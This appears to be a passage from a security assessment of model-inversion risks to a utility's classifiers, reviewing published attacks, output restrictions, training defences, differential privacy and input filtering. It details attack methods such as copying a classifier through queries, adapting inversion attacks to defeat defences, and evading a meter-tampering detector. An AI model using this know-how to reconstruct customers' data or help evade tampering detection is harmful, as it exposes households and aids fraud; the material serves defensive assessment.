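The result adds to the concern about very small classes. If a reconstructed "suspected tampering" curve resembled the average of a few homes, someone who already had those homes' readings might recognise them. The comparison is only rough, because Radovanovic and colleagues deliberately grouped similar homes and used almost a year of readings, while tampering cases may have little in common and the example detector covers one day at a time.

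### Copying a classifier through its answers

Wang and Srikantha, in *Stealthy Black-box Attacks on Deep Learning Non-intrusive Load Monitoring Models*, built surrogate models of a classifier that recognises appliances. The classifier takes an hour of one-minute readings and identifies which of six appliances, such as a furnace or dishwasher, are running at the end of the hour. The attacker begins with five invented hours, one of which is a constant 0.5 kW, and then follows these steps:

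1. Send the invented hours to the classifier and train a surrogate on its answers.
2. Change each hour gradually until the surrogate's answer switches.
3. Send the changed hours to the classifier, add its answers to the training data and retrain the surrogate.
4. Repeat until the surrogate is accurate enough or the queries run out.

For a classifier trained on one home, 1,210 queries that returned only labels produced a surrogate that agreed with it on 93% of test inputs. When the classifier returned probabilities, 2,174 queries produced 91% agreement. For a classifier trained on 25 homes, 2,816 queries produced 84% agreement. The appliance was on in half the test inputs and off in the other half, so a surrogate that always gave the same answer would have agreed about half the time.

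The attacker needed no real household's readings to start, and hiding the probabilities did not prevent the copying. An attacker might therefore be able to copy a tampering detector in the same way, though its inputs and classes differ.

Wang and Srikantha built the surrogates to find small changes to readings that would fool the original classifier, and did not try to recover its training data. An attacker could run a white-box inversion attack on such a surrogate, as Li and colleagues did with face recognition, but Wang and Srikantha's surrogates may be poorly suited to it. Their method concentrates on inputs where the classifier's answer switches, which are the most useful for evasion. Inversion also needs the surrogate to be accurate for inputs well inside a class, where the scores are highest.

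Madhavarapu, Bhattacharjee and Das, in *A Generative Model for Evasion Attacks in Smart Grid*, directly attacked a meter-tampering detector, again to evade detection. They used hourly readings from 220 homes in Texas and gave the attacker both the detector's design and its training data. The attacker kept the false readings close to the average for all homes to make the detector less likely to flag the meter. Because the attacker already had the training data, the experiment does not show whether the detector would leak it.

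### Evidence for the four example classifiers

None of these studies reconstructs training records from a utility's classifier. The attacks on classifiers are meant to cause wrong answers, while the other studies concern forecasting models, gap-filling models or the readings themselves. Almost all the utility data is about electricity consumption, and none of the studies covers water leaks, network intrusions or photographs of equipment.

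The table applies their findings, along with those on faces and personal records, to the four example classifiers.

| Classifier | Shown directly | Inferred from other data | Not settled by these studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meter-tampering detector | An attacker with the design and training data can make false readings harder to detect | Queries may be enough to copy it, and it may memorise individual homes as forecasting and gap-filling models do | Whether its scores or parameters allow someone to reconstruct a customer's curve |
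| Customer-support classifier | Nothing on utility account records | Attribute inference works on some census, hospital and survey data, often by using population patterns | Whether an attack on account records beats the baseline guess |
| Network fault or intrusion detector | Nothing on utility control-network data | Models trained on few sources may leak more about each one | Whether someone can reconstruct readings from a past incident |
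| Equipment-photograph classifier | Nothing on equipment photographs | Attacks can recover recognisable faces when each class is one person | Whether a class such as "urgent repair" reveals a particular site |

A company could test the tampering detector without using its own customers' data. Taleb, Meijer and Radovanovic, each with colleagues, used public half-hourly readings from London, which match the example detector's input. Those readings include no confirmed tampering cases, so testers would have to create some by altering the readings of selected homes. They should use several tampering methods, because a class made with only one would be unusually uniform, making its typical curve easier to reconstruct than it would be in practice.

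## Restricting outputs and changing how the model is trained

A utility can make inversion harder before it filters any inputs, either by returning less information from its classifier or by changing how it trains the model. These choices determine how much risk input filters and query monitoring must then address. Almost all the measurements come from face recognition, so they are better evidence of how each control works and fails than of how far it would protect a utility's customers.

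### Returning less from the classifier

Rounding can hide the small changes in score that guide a step-by-step search. For example, raising the six o'clock reading might lift the tampering detector's score from 0.411 to 0.414. If the company rounds scores to two decimals, the attacker sees 0.41 both times and cannot tell that the change helped.

The 2015 face-recognition paper tested rounding on its simplest classifier, using steps of between 0.001 and 0.1. With steps of 0.05, the score-only attack produced no recognisable face, and with steps of 0.1 it produced a blank image. Rounding to two decimal places is five times finer than rounding to steps of 0.05. The attack also made no allowance for rounding. An attacker who expected it could raise the reading by enough to change the rounded score, or use a search that does not estimate gradients.

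#### Returning only the top class

Attackers can still use a classifier's output when it is only a label, the coarsest possible rounding of a score. In *Stealthy Shield Defense*, Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran score-based and label-only attacks on a face recogniser trained on FaceScrub, with five reconstructions for each of 100 people. The last column of the table shows attack accuracy after they added their defence, which alters the scores before the classifier returns them.

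| Attack | What the attacker sees | No defence | Altered scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2FMI | Scores | 19.6% | 1.6% |
| Mirror | Scores | 55.2% | 32.2% |
| BREP-MI | Labels | 50.6% | 9.2% |
| LOKT | Labels | 90.2% | 15.8% |

Hiding the scores would not have protected this model, because LOKT, the surrogate-model attack from *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer*, needs only labels. LOKT's lead over Mirror doesn't mean that scores are harmless, because an attacker who receives scores can ignore them and run LOKT.

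The LOKT paper also suggests why labels are enough. Neural networks tend to learn the clearest examples of a class first. A generated face that strongly resembles one person usually gets a high score from the target, and a surrogate trained on the target's labels learns such faces early. The faces that score highest on the surrogate therefore tend to score highly on the target, even though the attacker never sees the target's scores.

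Hiding scores still helps in some cases. In Liu and Zhu's palm-print test, the label-only attack recovered far fewer identities than the score-based one. Hiding scores helps most clearly when an attacker sees an output and tries to recover the private input behind it, because a two-class label on a contractor's screen carries at most one bit about the customer's load curve.

*Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (2024), a survey of inversion attacks and defences, describes a compromise in which the model returns only its k largest scores. That could hide the small scores of a photograph classifier with many condition grades. It would hide nothing in the output of the two-class tampering detector, because either score can be calculated from the other.

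#### When operators need the scores

Suppose the tampering detector flags 400 homes in a week and the company can inspect 50. With labels alone, the company would have to choose at random or by some other rule, while scores let it start with the strongest cases. Staff also need scores to adjust the threshold when too many inspections find nothing, and to spot inputs unlike those the model was trained on.

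These uses are mostly internal, so the company can keep full scores in its own system and return less to outside parties. A contractor may need only the week's 50 addresses in order of priority. Another firm that queries the detector through the supplier interface may need only the label. The internal table of scores then needs strict access controls, because it holds the information the company withholds from everyone else.

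#### Altering the scores

The defence that Zhuang and colleagues tested changes each confidence vector in two steps. It first draws a class at random, strongly favouring classes with high scores. It then moves the vector towards the average vector for that class, subject to a limit:

total change ≤ ε × H, where H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the original score for class k, ε sets the strength of the defence, and H is the entropy of the scores. Entropy is highest when all the scores are equal and close to zero for a confident answer, so the defence barely changes confident answers.

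If the paper's FaceScrub settings were applied to the tampering detector, and tampered curves scored 0.90 on average and normal ones 0.03, a curve that scored 0.98 would come back as about 0.96. A curve that scored 0.55 would come back as 0.72 about 73% of the time and as 0.38 otherwise, so its label would depend on chance. A company would struggle to justify an inspection on that basis, which is another reason to keep the original scores for internal use.

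On FaceScrub, the defence reduced recognition accuracy only from 98.2% to 97.0%. Liu and Zhu found it much less effective on iris images. It lowered the success rate of a score-based attack from 90.67% to 82.67%, and that of BREP-MI from 66% to 65.33%, a difference of one person in 150.

An attacker could also exploit the random draw by sending the same curve many times, seeing both possible answers, and using their frequencies to infer something about the original score. Zhuang and colleagues suggest deriving the random choice from the input, so that identical or nearly identical inputs always get the same draw. They discuss the attack and the remedy but don't test either.

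#### Withholding explanations

Wang and Luan list attacks that refine a reconstruction using attribution maps, which show how much each part of an input contributed to an answer. For the tampering detector, such a map would show the attacker which of the 48 readings to change next. Direct measurements of the benefit are scarce, so the argument for withholding these maps rests on this mechanism and on how much information they carry.

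Customers can still receive the main factors behind a decision, as Ofgem suggests. The company could choose a reason, such as "unusually low use overnight", from a fixed list and show the 48 contributions only to staff who investigate complaints. It should check that the reasons do not disclose a sensitive field, such as medical equipment, to someone else who can see the account.

### Changing how the model is trained

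Output controls do not protect against someone who has the model file. Training defences change the file itself, and researchers have proposed several that work in different ways.

BiDO, short for bilateral dependency optimisation, adds two terms to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification error + λₓ × d(X, Z) − λᵧ × d(Z, Y)

X is the input, Z the values inside the network and Y the label. The function d measures how strongly two sets of values depend on each other, and the two λ values set the weight of each term. The first term penalises the network for carrying details of the input forward, and the second rewards it for keeping what predicts the label. If λₓ is too high, the network's outputs start to lose their dependence on the input, which protects against inversion but makes the classifier useless.

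MIDRE blanks out a random part of each training image, so no training pass includes a complete face. A version for load curves could overwrite a random stretch of readings, but this might erase the overnight gap that showed the meter had been bypassed, leaving a normal-looking curve labelled "suspected tampering".

Negative label smoothing changes the labels. With C classes and a smoothing factor α, each label becomes:

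new label = (1 − α) × old label + α / C

With three classes, an example from the first has the label (1, 0, 0). Ordinary smoothing with α = 0.3 turns this into (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), which teaches the model to be less certain. With α = −0.3 it becomes (1.2, −0.1, −0.1). No set of probabilities can match that target, so training keeps pushing the model towards complete certainty.

Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2023), in *Be Careful What You Smooth For*, illustrated the effect with a small network that sorted points on a plane into three classes. A simple inversion attack on the model trained with ordinary smoothing took 3,113 steps and ended 0.65 units from the nearest training point. Without smoothing, the attack took 763 steps and ended 3.23 units away. With negative smoothing, it reached its target score after 53 steps and stopped near the edge of the class, far from any training point.

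In a face-recognition test on FaceScrub, negative label smoothing cut the accuracy of the white-box attack PPA from 94.3% to 14.3%, while recognition accuracy fell from 94.9% to 91.5%. Ordinary label smoothing raised PPA's accuracy on CelebA from 81.8% to 92.9%, and the increase was larger when each class had few training examples. Developers often use ordinary smoothing to improve a model's accuracy, so an assessor should ask whether a classifier with a small "suspected tampering" class was trained with it.

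Mixup trains the model on blends of two examples and their labels:

x = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ and y = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

The training program draws λ at random for each blend. With λ = 0.7, the model trains on an image that is 70% one face and 30% another, and learns to divide its scores in the same proportion. If 1% of a tampering detector's training curves involve tampering, a tampered curve will be blended with a normal one 99% of the time, so the model will rarely train on an undiluted case. The company should measure how many real tampering cases the detector still finds, since overall accuracy could hide a large drop in detection.

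### Protection through false certainty

In *Confidently Wrong*, Zhang and colleagues asked why these defences work. They trained ResNet-152, a deep image network, on FaceScrub and measured the average top score it gave to faces of people outside the training data. A reliable model should give these faces low top scores.

| Training method | Recognition accuracy | Average top score for strangers | PPA attack accuracy |
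|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.39% | 0.42 | 85.93% |
| BiDO | 92.54% | 0.60 | 49.40% |
| MIDRE | 90.60% | 0.88 | 23.33% |
| Negative label smoothing | 92.21% | 0.90 | 16.00% |
| Mixup | 94.64% | 0.27 | 10.93% |

BiDO, MIDRE and negative label smoothing all made the model more certain about faces of people it wasn't trained on, which the paper calls false certainty. This disrupts PPA because the attack starts from random generated faces, which are also unfamiliar to the model. An ordinary model gives these faces low scores for the target person, and the scores rise as a face gets closer to the target. A falsely certain model may give a near-perfect score to a face that looks nothing like the target, so the attack has almost no room to raise the score and stops early.

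Across eight versions of each defence, greater certainty about strangers went with lower attack accuracy, with correlations between −0.91 and −0.96. To test whether certainty was a cause, Zhang and colleagues changed it directly by dividing the network's raw outputs, oₖ, by a temperature T before turning them into scores:

scoreₖ = exp(oₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(oⱼ / T)

With raw outputs of 4 and 0, the top score is 0.98 at temperature T = 1 and 0.73 at T = 4. The order of the classes never changes, so the predicted label stays the same.

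Softening a defended model's scores by raising T from 4 to 35 increased attack accuracy from 29% (24% in the paper's introduction) to 84%. Sharpening an ordinary model's scores reduced it from 90% to 56%. The defended model evidently still contained much of the information about faces, and its scores had been steering the attack away from it.

This matters because an attacker with the model file can soften the scores too. So can an attacker who receives the full confidence vector with enough decimal places, since the calculation needs only the scores.

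False certainty explains only part of the drop in attack accuracy. Even after the softening, accuracy stayed below the 90% reached against the ordinary model. A variant of BiDO that also trains on strangers' faces lowered the average top score to 0.22, yet PPA's accuracy rose only from 49.40% to 52.39%.

A detector that gives falsely certain scores would cause utilities other problems. A household that installs a heat pump may produce a curve unlike anything in the training data, and such a detector could give it a score of 0.99 for tampering. Any input filter that relies on low scores to catch unfamiliar curves would also miss this one.

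Mixup seemed to avoid this drawback. Attacks were least accurate against it in seven of eight combinations of dataset, network and attack, and it made the model less certain about strangers. Soft labels alone do not explain the result, because ordinary label smoothing also uses them and left PPA's accuracy at 86.27%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the protection to blending inputs, which weakens the gradients that guide the attack. They did not adapt the attack to any of the defences.

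### When the attacker adapts

Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, made two simple changes to PPA. They multiplied its initial learning rate, which controls step size, by ten so that the search could escape places where small steps got stuck. They also replaced its loss function. One version uses a negatively smoothed loss, which borrows the idea behind the defence.

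The new loss keeps the search going when the model's score for the target person, p, is already close to 1. An ordinary cross-entropy loss pushes the corresponding raw output upwards with a gradient of size 1 − p. With α = −0.05 and hundreds of classes, the size becomes about 1.05 − p. At p = 0.999, that is 0.051 instead of 0.001, about 50 times larger.

The table shows attack accuracy against ResNet-152. "Strongest" means the highest result from the standard attack and the two adapted versions.

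| Training method | FaceScrub, standard | FaceScrub, strongest | CelebA, standard | CelebA, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.3% | 96.9% | 45.9% | 69.5% |
| BiDO | 75.4% | 87.6% | 36.2% | 52.1% |
| MIDRE | 45.6% | 70.4% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Negative label smoothing | 10.5% | 69.2% | 34.0% | 35.9% |
| Mixup | 48.8% | 90.6% | 25.6% | 66.8% |

On FaceScrub, the adapted attacks increased measured leakage by factors ranging from 1.16 for BiDO to 6.59 for negative label smoothing. The only model they did not affect was an experimental tool trained to be as easy to fool as possible.

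The defences still gave some protection when the strongest attacks on defended and ordinary models were compared. Negative label smoothing left attack accuracy 28 points lower on FaceScrub and 34 points lower on CelebA. Mixup's advantage shrank to 6 points on FaceScrub and 3 points on CelebA. MIDRE still had the lowest attack accuracy in the table on CelebA, but its recognition accuracy there was 75.6%, compared with 84.5% for the ordinary model, so some of the difference may reflect a worse classifier.

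Testing changes to an attack one at a time can miss a weakness in a defence. According to Smith and colleagues, the researchers who invented negative label smoothing had tested it against a different loss and a higher learning rate, but never against the two together. Trying a second attack can also expose a weakness, even if that attack is unmodified. With its standard settings, IF-GMI, which also adjusts values inside the image generator, reached 76.1% against Mixup on FaceScrub and 77.4% against MIDRE.

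Zhang and Smith, each with colleagues, tested white-box attacks on faces. Zhuang and colleagues' black-box results suggest that training defences can also fail when the attacker sees only labels. On FaceScrub, the LOKT attack's accuracy fell from 90.2% to 82.2% with BiDO and 84.8% with negative label smoothing. Both defences did better on CelebA, where the attack's accuracy fell from 50.2% to 30.8% and 33.6% respectively.

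#### Why the Mixup results differ

Against the standard PPA attack on FaceScrub, Mixup held attack accuracy to 10.93% in one paper and 48.8% in the other. The most likely reason for the difference is how strongly each team blended the images. Both drew the blending weight λ from a beta distribution, but Zhang and colleagues set the strength parameter that controls its shape to 2.5, while Smith and colleagues used 0.4.

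The smaller share of a blend averages 33% at a strength of 2.5 and 16% at 0.4. At 0.4, more than a third of the blends are at least 95% one image, so many of the faces used to train the model at that strength were almost unaltered.

The two papers also differ in the attack they used. Smith and colleagues' figure of 90.6% comes from an adapted attack on a weakly blended model, and neither paper reports an adapted attack on a strongly blended one, so both results can be right. A company that wanted to rely on strong blending would have to test it against an adapted attack itself.

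#### A possible trade-off with robustness

Smith and colleagues also question how researchers score reconstructions, which is usually with an ordinary face recogniser. They trained a second recogniser by adversarial training, adding small, deliberately misleading changes to the training images so that it would learn to rely on features that such changes cannot easily disturb. These tend to be visible features, such as the shape of the eyes and nose.

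The two evaluators then scored the same images, reconstructed from an adversarially trained target model. The ordinary evaluator recognised the intended person in 43.0% of them, and the second evaluator did so in 90.1%. For the ordinary target model, the rates were 82.3% and 46.3% respectively, so the second evaluator does not always give a higher estimate of leakage.

The researchers propose that inversion and robustness are linked. A robust model keeps its accuracy when someone makes tiny changes to an input to fool it. This requires the model to rely on visible features, which an attacker's image generator can reproduce. Using 16 models, the researchers fitted a formula that predicts leakage from ordinary and robust accuracy, then tested it on 32 others. Its typical error was 28 percentage points with the standard attack and evaluator, and 16 points with adapted attacks and the second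 evaluator. The second result supports a link, but the error is still too large for judging a particular model.

If the link holds for load curves, training the tampering detector to hide customers' data could make it easier for a thief to escape detection by reshaping readings, while training it to resist such evasion could reveal more about the curves.

Mixup might be an exception. In Zhang and colleagues' FaceScrub test, it lowered robust accuracy by 9 points at one level of disturbance and PPA's accuracy by 75 points. But an adapted attack might recover much of that loss, and Smith and colleagues leave open whether any practical defence can avoid the trade-off.

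### Differential privacy

The defences so far have only test results behind them, and a better attack can overturn those. Differential privacy comes with a mathematical guarantee that holds against any attacker, including one who knows the method and has the model file. In its basic form, it requires that for any two training sets D and D′ that differ by one record, and for any set S of possible models:

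P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S)

A small ε means that adding or removing the record hardly changes which model the company is likely to get. Most practical versions also allow a small probability, δ, of exceeding the bound. For neural networks, the usual method calculates a separate gradient for each record, shrinks any that exceed a fixed size, and adds random noise to their sum. The shrinking limits how much any one record can change the model, and the noise hides the remaining effect.

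Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from a model about whether a record was in its training data. Whatever odds an attacker starts with, studying the model can multiply them by at most e^ε, so a claim that a model was trained with differential privacy means little without the value of ε. Suppose the attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that a household's record was used. Studying the model can raise that to at most 1.1% if ε is 0.1, 2.7% if it is 1, 17% if it is 3 and 97% if it is 8.

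Retraining the model on the same record weakens the bound, but querying the model more often does not, because every answer comes from the same parameters. A household whose record is used to train 12 monthly versions, each with an ε of 1, has a combined bound of 12, which is practically no protection.

The company also has to decide what counts as one record. If each daily curve has an ε of 0.1, a household with 30 curves in the training data has a bound of 3. The guarantee should therefore cover all of a household's curves together. That requires more noise, which does the most harm in a small class. If the confirmed tampering cases come from a few dozen homes, noise that hides any one of them may also hide the pattern that the detector needs to learn.

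The guarantee does not cover some kinds of inversion. An attacker can still learn patterns in the population, as in the hospital test described earlier, and might still infer the private input behind an observed output. For a classifier that recognises pumping stations, a guarantee for each day's record would still let an attacker learn a station's normal routine from hundreds of days of records.

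This may be why a defence designed against inversion can do better in tests. *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Mutual Information Regularization* (2020) presents a training method that limits how much the model's predictions reveal about its inputs. It reports that the method outperformed differential privacy against both black-box and white-box attacks. The method offers no comparable guarantee for individual records, so a company worried about particular customers might still prefer differential privacy.

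### Retesting a defended classifier

After adding any of these controls, the company should repeat its inversion tests with an adaptive attacker. The attribute-inference and reconstruction tests described earlier still apply, with some additions:

1. Train an ordinary version on the same data and attack both versions in the same way. Otherwise, a stronger attack could make a useful defence look worthless, or a weak one could make a useless defence look good.
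2. Tell the testers exactly which defence is in place. Let them change the loss, learning rate and temperature, both separately and in combination.
3. Run a second published attack that searches differently, and a label-only attack if any user can query the classifier.
4. For rounded scores, let the testers make larger changes to the inputs. For randomised scores, let them repeat queries and average the answers.
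5. Report the strongest result for each class, along with the defended model's ability to find real cases in that class.

Attribute inference is the attack to adapt for the customer-support classifier. If the classifier is a decision tree, the position of the sensitive question in the tree may matter. In the 2015 decision-tree study described earlier, the researchers forced the steak-survey tree to consider the sensitive answer at different stages. When it came first, the tree predicted steak preference best, and the attack was only about 1% more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. Putting the sensitive question first may therefore limit the attack without making the classifier less accurate. The retest should also report the attack's precision and recall, because accuracy alone can hide exposed individuals, as it did in the same survey.

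## Checking and cleaning inputs before they reach the model

Restricting outputs and changing the training both leave an attacker free to choose what to send to the model. Input sanitisation limits that choice, but not for an attacker who has the model file or a surrogate.

### Where the advice comes from

OWASP (2023) makes the most direct recommendation to check inputs as a defence against inversion, in entry ML03 of its *Machine Learning Security Top 10*. It advises checking the "format, range, and consistency" of inputs, and says this can stop attackers from supplying data that helps them invert the model. It cites no evidence for this, and still labels the whole list a draft that changes frequently.

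Other parts of the entry also call for caution. One of its two example attacks is an advertiser disguising bots as human users, which is evasion rather than inversion. The entry also recommends explaining predictions, or letting users inspect the model's internal representations, as ways to detect and prevent inversion. This could help attackers, since Liu and Zhu reconstructed face photographs from such representations.

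OWASP is more careful in its newer guidance in *Input threats*. It argues that unusual input is suspicious because attackers behave differently from normal users, but accepts that some malicious inputs look normal and some unusual ones are harmless. The four papers it cites for this control cover recognising unfamiliar inputs and related training and robustness problems, and none is about inversion.

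The same guidance is inconsistent about whether anomalous input handling applies to inversion. It includes this among the general controls for attacks made through queries but omits it from the specific list for inversion, which includes monitoring, rate limits, access control, less precise scores and smaller models.

Few studies appear to have tested input filters directly against inversion, and the survey by Zhou and colleagues describes post-deployment defences as changes to the model's outputs, not its inputs. The main exception is *Robust Privacy*, which adds noise to inputs instead of rejecting them. The case for the other controls rests mostly on working out which queries they would block, with some support from research on evasion.

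### Format and range checks

A format check on the tampering detector confirms that a query contains the right number of readings and that all of them are numbers. If the system counts half-hours in local time, the days when the clocks change have 46 or 50 readings, so a check that requires 48 would reject genuine data from every household twice a year.

A range check compares each reading with what is physically possible. A home with a 100-amp supply at 230 volts can draw at most about 23 kW, or 11.5 kWh in half an hour. A consistency check compares values with each other. For example, the day's readings should add up to the change in the meter's running total.

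These checks stop the crudest reconstruction attempts, in which the search produces negative or impossibly large readings. Range limits alone would accept the meaningless curve described earlier, which alternates between zero and the maximum. With a maximum of 11.5 kWh, that curve totals 276 kWh for the day, far more than an ordinary home uses, so a limit on the daily total would reject it.

More careful attacks easily pass format and range checks. In the medical-equipment example, both versions of the customer's record are valid. A generator trained on published load curves produces readings that stay within the limits and have ordinary totals. The checks are still worth having because they are easy to run and catch faulty data, but a company should not count them as protection against either attack.

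### Matching a query to a real meter or account

A stronger control is to accept only an account or case number from the user, instead of a full record. The system checks that the user is allowed to see that account, fetches the record from the company's own database and runs the classifier on it.

This blocks the attribute-inference attack at its second step, because the user cannot change "medical equipment" from "no" to "yes" and compare the answers. It also blocks a step-by-step search for a load curve and any attack that depends on submitting generated curves. Unlike a plausibility check, it works no matter how realistic the invented input is.

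No published experiment seems to have measured the effect on inversion, but the reasoning is simple. These attacks need answers to inputs of the attacker's choosing, and the control does not provide them. It leaves several other risks:

- Someone who sees a customer's real score can still try to infer the record behind it.
- A user with access to many accounts can study how real records and answers are related, and learn a pattern that helps with guesses about other customers.
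- A customer can still change the readings at their own meter, one curve a day.
- An insider or a stolen login has the same access as the legitimate user, a limit that OWASP also notes for access control in general.

Some users have to send their own data. The firm on the supplier interface may submit curves from its clients' meters. If the energy company already holds those readings, it can compare the two copies and reject a curve that does not match. The comparison should be exact where possible, because a tolerance of 0.05 kWh per reading would let the sender change every reading by up to that much.

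If the company does not hold the readings, it could require each meter to attach a digital signature, which would show whether anyone had changed the readings afterwards. Many existing systems will not support this, in which case the company has to assume that the sender can submit any readings, and rely on other controls.

Binding also rules out some legitimate uses, such as an adviser checking how a customer's support category would change if their circumstances changed. The company could offer this through a separate service that returns only a label, and keep the main classifier closed to invented records.

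### Detecting inputs unlike the training data

An out-of-distribution check tries to recognise an input that is possible but unfamiliar. For tables of numbers, OWASP suggests several measures of distance from the training data, including the Mahalanobis distance:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the submitted curve and μ is the average training curve. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each reading varies and how the readings vary together. The company rejects or flags a curve when d exceeds a threshold.

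The advantage over a range check is easiest to see with two readings, at 18:00 and 18:30. Suppose they have a correlation of 0.9, so a home that uses a lot at 18:00 usually uses a lot at 18:30. If a and b are the readings' distances from their averages, in standard deviations, the formula becomes:

d² = (a² − 2 × 0.9 × ab + b²) / (1 − 0.9²)

A curve with both readings one standard deviation above average has a distance of about 1.0. If the first reading is one standard deviation above average and the second is one below, the distance is about 4.5, because that combination is rare even though each reading is ordinary on its own.

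Such a check could catch an unrestricted search that produces jagged, meaningless curves. It could also reject the real tampering that the detector is meant to find, because a meter that someone bypasses at 18:15 may show the same kind of sudden drop.

#### How many unfamiliar inputs get through

Another method treats an input as unfamiliar if the classifier's highest confidence score is low. Zhang and colleagues measured how well this distinguishes between photographs of people a face recogniser was trained to identify and photographs of strangers.

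The table shows how many strangers would pass if the company set the threshold to accept 95% of photographs of known people. The last column is the AUC, the chance that a known person's photograph gets a higher top score than a stranger's.

| Training method | Strangers accepted | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.44% | 93.38% |
| BiDO | 23.00% | 94.54% |
| MIDRE | 27.80% | 89.54% |
| Negative label smoothing | 97.55% | 93.68% |

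With negative label smoothing, the filter would be nearly useless at this threshold because of the false certainty described earlier. A small group of genuine photographs get very low scores, so to accept 95% of genuine photographs, the company has to set the threshold so low that almost every stranger passes too. The AUC does not reflect this problem. It is slightly higher than the ordinary model's because most known people still score above most strangers.

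Together, the two figures imply that a threshold rejecting 10% of genuine photographs would admit at most about 29% of strangers. An assessor should therefore ask for the acceptance rate at the threshold in use, not just the AUC.

These figures matter for inversion because generator-based attacks start from faces of people outside the training classes. The score-only attack SMILE, for example, begins with 2,500 random generated faces. If a filter rejected them at the same rate as photographs of strangers, about 490 would reach the ordinary model and about 2,440 would reach the one trained with negative label smoothing. These are rough estimates because Zhang and colleagues tested real photographs and did not run an attack through a filter. Later queries should be harder to reject, because a successful search moves towards images that resemble the training data.

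A more basic problem with the tampering detector is that it has to work for new customers, so it should accept curves from households that were not in the training data. A face recogniser differs because each class is one person, which makes a stranger's face unfamiliar to it. A generator trained on published load curves produces curves like those of new customers, so the filter has little to detect even at the start of the attack.

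OWASP says that checks for unusual input often fail against evasion attacks, because attackers design their inputs to resemble normal ones. That finding does not apply directly to inversion, but the filter has the same difficulty detecting realistic generated curves.

#### What the filter itself reveals

A filter can also create a new leak. OWASP describes comparing each input with a reference dataset, typically the training data. A filter built this way may store customers' raw load curves, as a support vector machine can, and anyone who receives a copy of the filter would then receive the curves too.

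Someone who can only send queries also learns from a refusal. A two-class detector that can refuse has three possible responses, so each response can carry up to 1.58 bits instead of 1. If the refusal depends on the distance to the nearest training curve, the extra information is directly about individual records.

The company can reduce this risk by building the filter from published curves or from averages and covariances across many homes. The filter belongs in the exposure inventory, and testers should attack it together with the classifier.

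### Rounding and smoothing readings

The controls described so far accept or reject an input. Rounding an input's values keeps the input but removes detail. Unlike rounding the model's scores, this prevents some changes to the input from reaching the model.

Suppose the company rounds every reading to the nearest 0.1 kWh before passing it to the detector. An attacker changes one reading from 1.21 to 1.23. Both round to 1.2, so the detector receives the same curve and returns the same score, even if it reports that score to ten decimal places. The attacker can't tell from the score whether the change helped.

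If inputs are rounded to the nearest 0.1 kWh, a change larger than 0.1 kWh always alters the value the model receives. Raising 1.21 to 1.33, for example, changes the rounded value from 1.2 to 1.3. Some smaller changes get through too, since 1.24 rounds to 1.2 and 1.26 to 1.3. If the starting value is equally likely to fall anywhere between two rounding points, a change of 0.02 has a one-in-five chance of altering the rounded value. Rounding therefore makes a search in small steps less informative but does not stop a search in larger steps.

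It also leaves an enormous number of possible inputs. With a maximum of 11.5 kWh, a reading rounded to 0.1 kWh can take 116 values, so a full curve still needs about 329 bits to describe, compared with about 488 for readings to 0.01 kWh.

If the classifier receives only rounded readings, its score cannot reveal the digits that the company removed. Someone who sees a household's score could at best learn the rounded readings. This guarantee helps little in practice, because readings rounded to 0.1 kWh can still show when people are awake or out.

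Rounding inputs does little to prevent attribute inference. Rounding a customer's payment history does not hide whether the medical-equipment field is "yes" or "no". Merging categories is the nearest equivalent for such fields, but it hides a value only if the classifier can work without that value.

#### The cost in rare cases

Rounding can remove the evidence the detector needs. Suppose a home uses 0.04 kWh in each half-hour overnight, mostly for a fridge, and a bypassed meter would record 0.00. Both round to 0.0 at one decimal place, so the detector can no longer distinguish the bypass from normal low usage. Overall accuracy might hardly change, because few customers tamper with their meters and most homes use more than this.

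A finer rounding step at low readings would preserve the difference but also let smaller changes through. The company should choose the step by testing how well the attack works and how well the model detects rare cases, and train the model on readings rounded in the same way.

Smoothing replaces each reading with an average of itself and its neighbours. With a three-reading average, raising one reading by 0.03 kWh raises three of the model's inputs by 0.01 each. The change reaches the model in a weaker form, so an attacker who sees precise scores can still observe its effect. Smoothing also blurs short gaps in consumption, which may be the best sign of tampering.

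#### Evidence borrowed from evasion

OWASP recommends "input distortion" (added noise, smoothing or image compression) only against evasion and data poisoning. An evasive input often depends on exact values, so a slight change can make it fail. OWASP warns that distortion can reduce accuracy, that attackers can work around it, and that black-box attacks do not depend on the gradients it disrupts.

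Input sanitisation may help less against inversion, because the attack does not need any particular input to succeed and uses each answer only to decide where to search next. PPA's final selection favours faces whose scores stay high under random alterations, so distortion by the company is less likely to change their class.

OWASP also describes using distortion to detect suspicious inputs. The system runs the model on the original input and on a simplified copy, then flags the input if the two outputs differ sharply. This might catch meaningless inputs whose scores change easily, but it would probably miss a realistic load curve, whose score should change little after slight rounding.

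### Keeping the answer constant around an input

Ordinary rounding has sharp boundaries, and two almost identical readings can fall on either side of one. *Robust Privacy* aims to give every input some room around it within which the answer provably stays the same. It uses randomised smoothing, a technique from research on evasion:

1. Make many copies of the input.
2. Add independent random noise to every number in each copy.
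3. Run the classifier on all the copies.
4. Return only the class that wins the most votes.

The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the votes are sufficiently one-sided, no input within a distance R can produce a different winner:

R = (σ / 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here p_A is a cautious lower estimate of the winning class's share of the vote, and p_B is a cautious upper estimate for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33.

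Suppose the company adds noise of 0.1 kWh to the tampering detector's readings and establishes that the detector would label at least 99% of noisy copies "normal". Then R = 0.05 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 0.23 kWh. This distance is the square root of the summed squared changes, so changing one reading by up to 0.23 kWh cannot change the label. If all 48 readings change by the same amount, the guarantee covers only about 0.033 kWh each.

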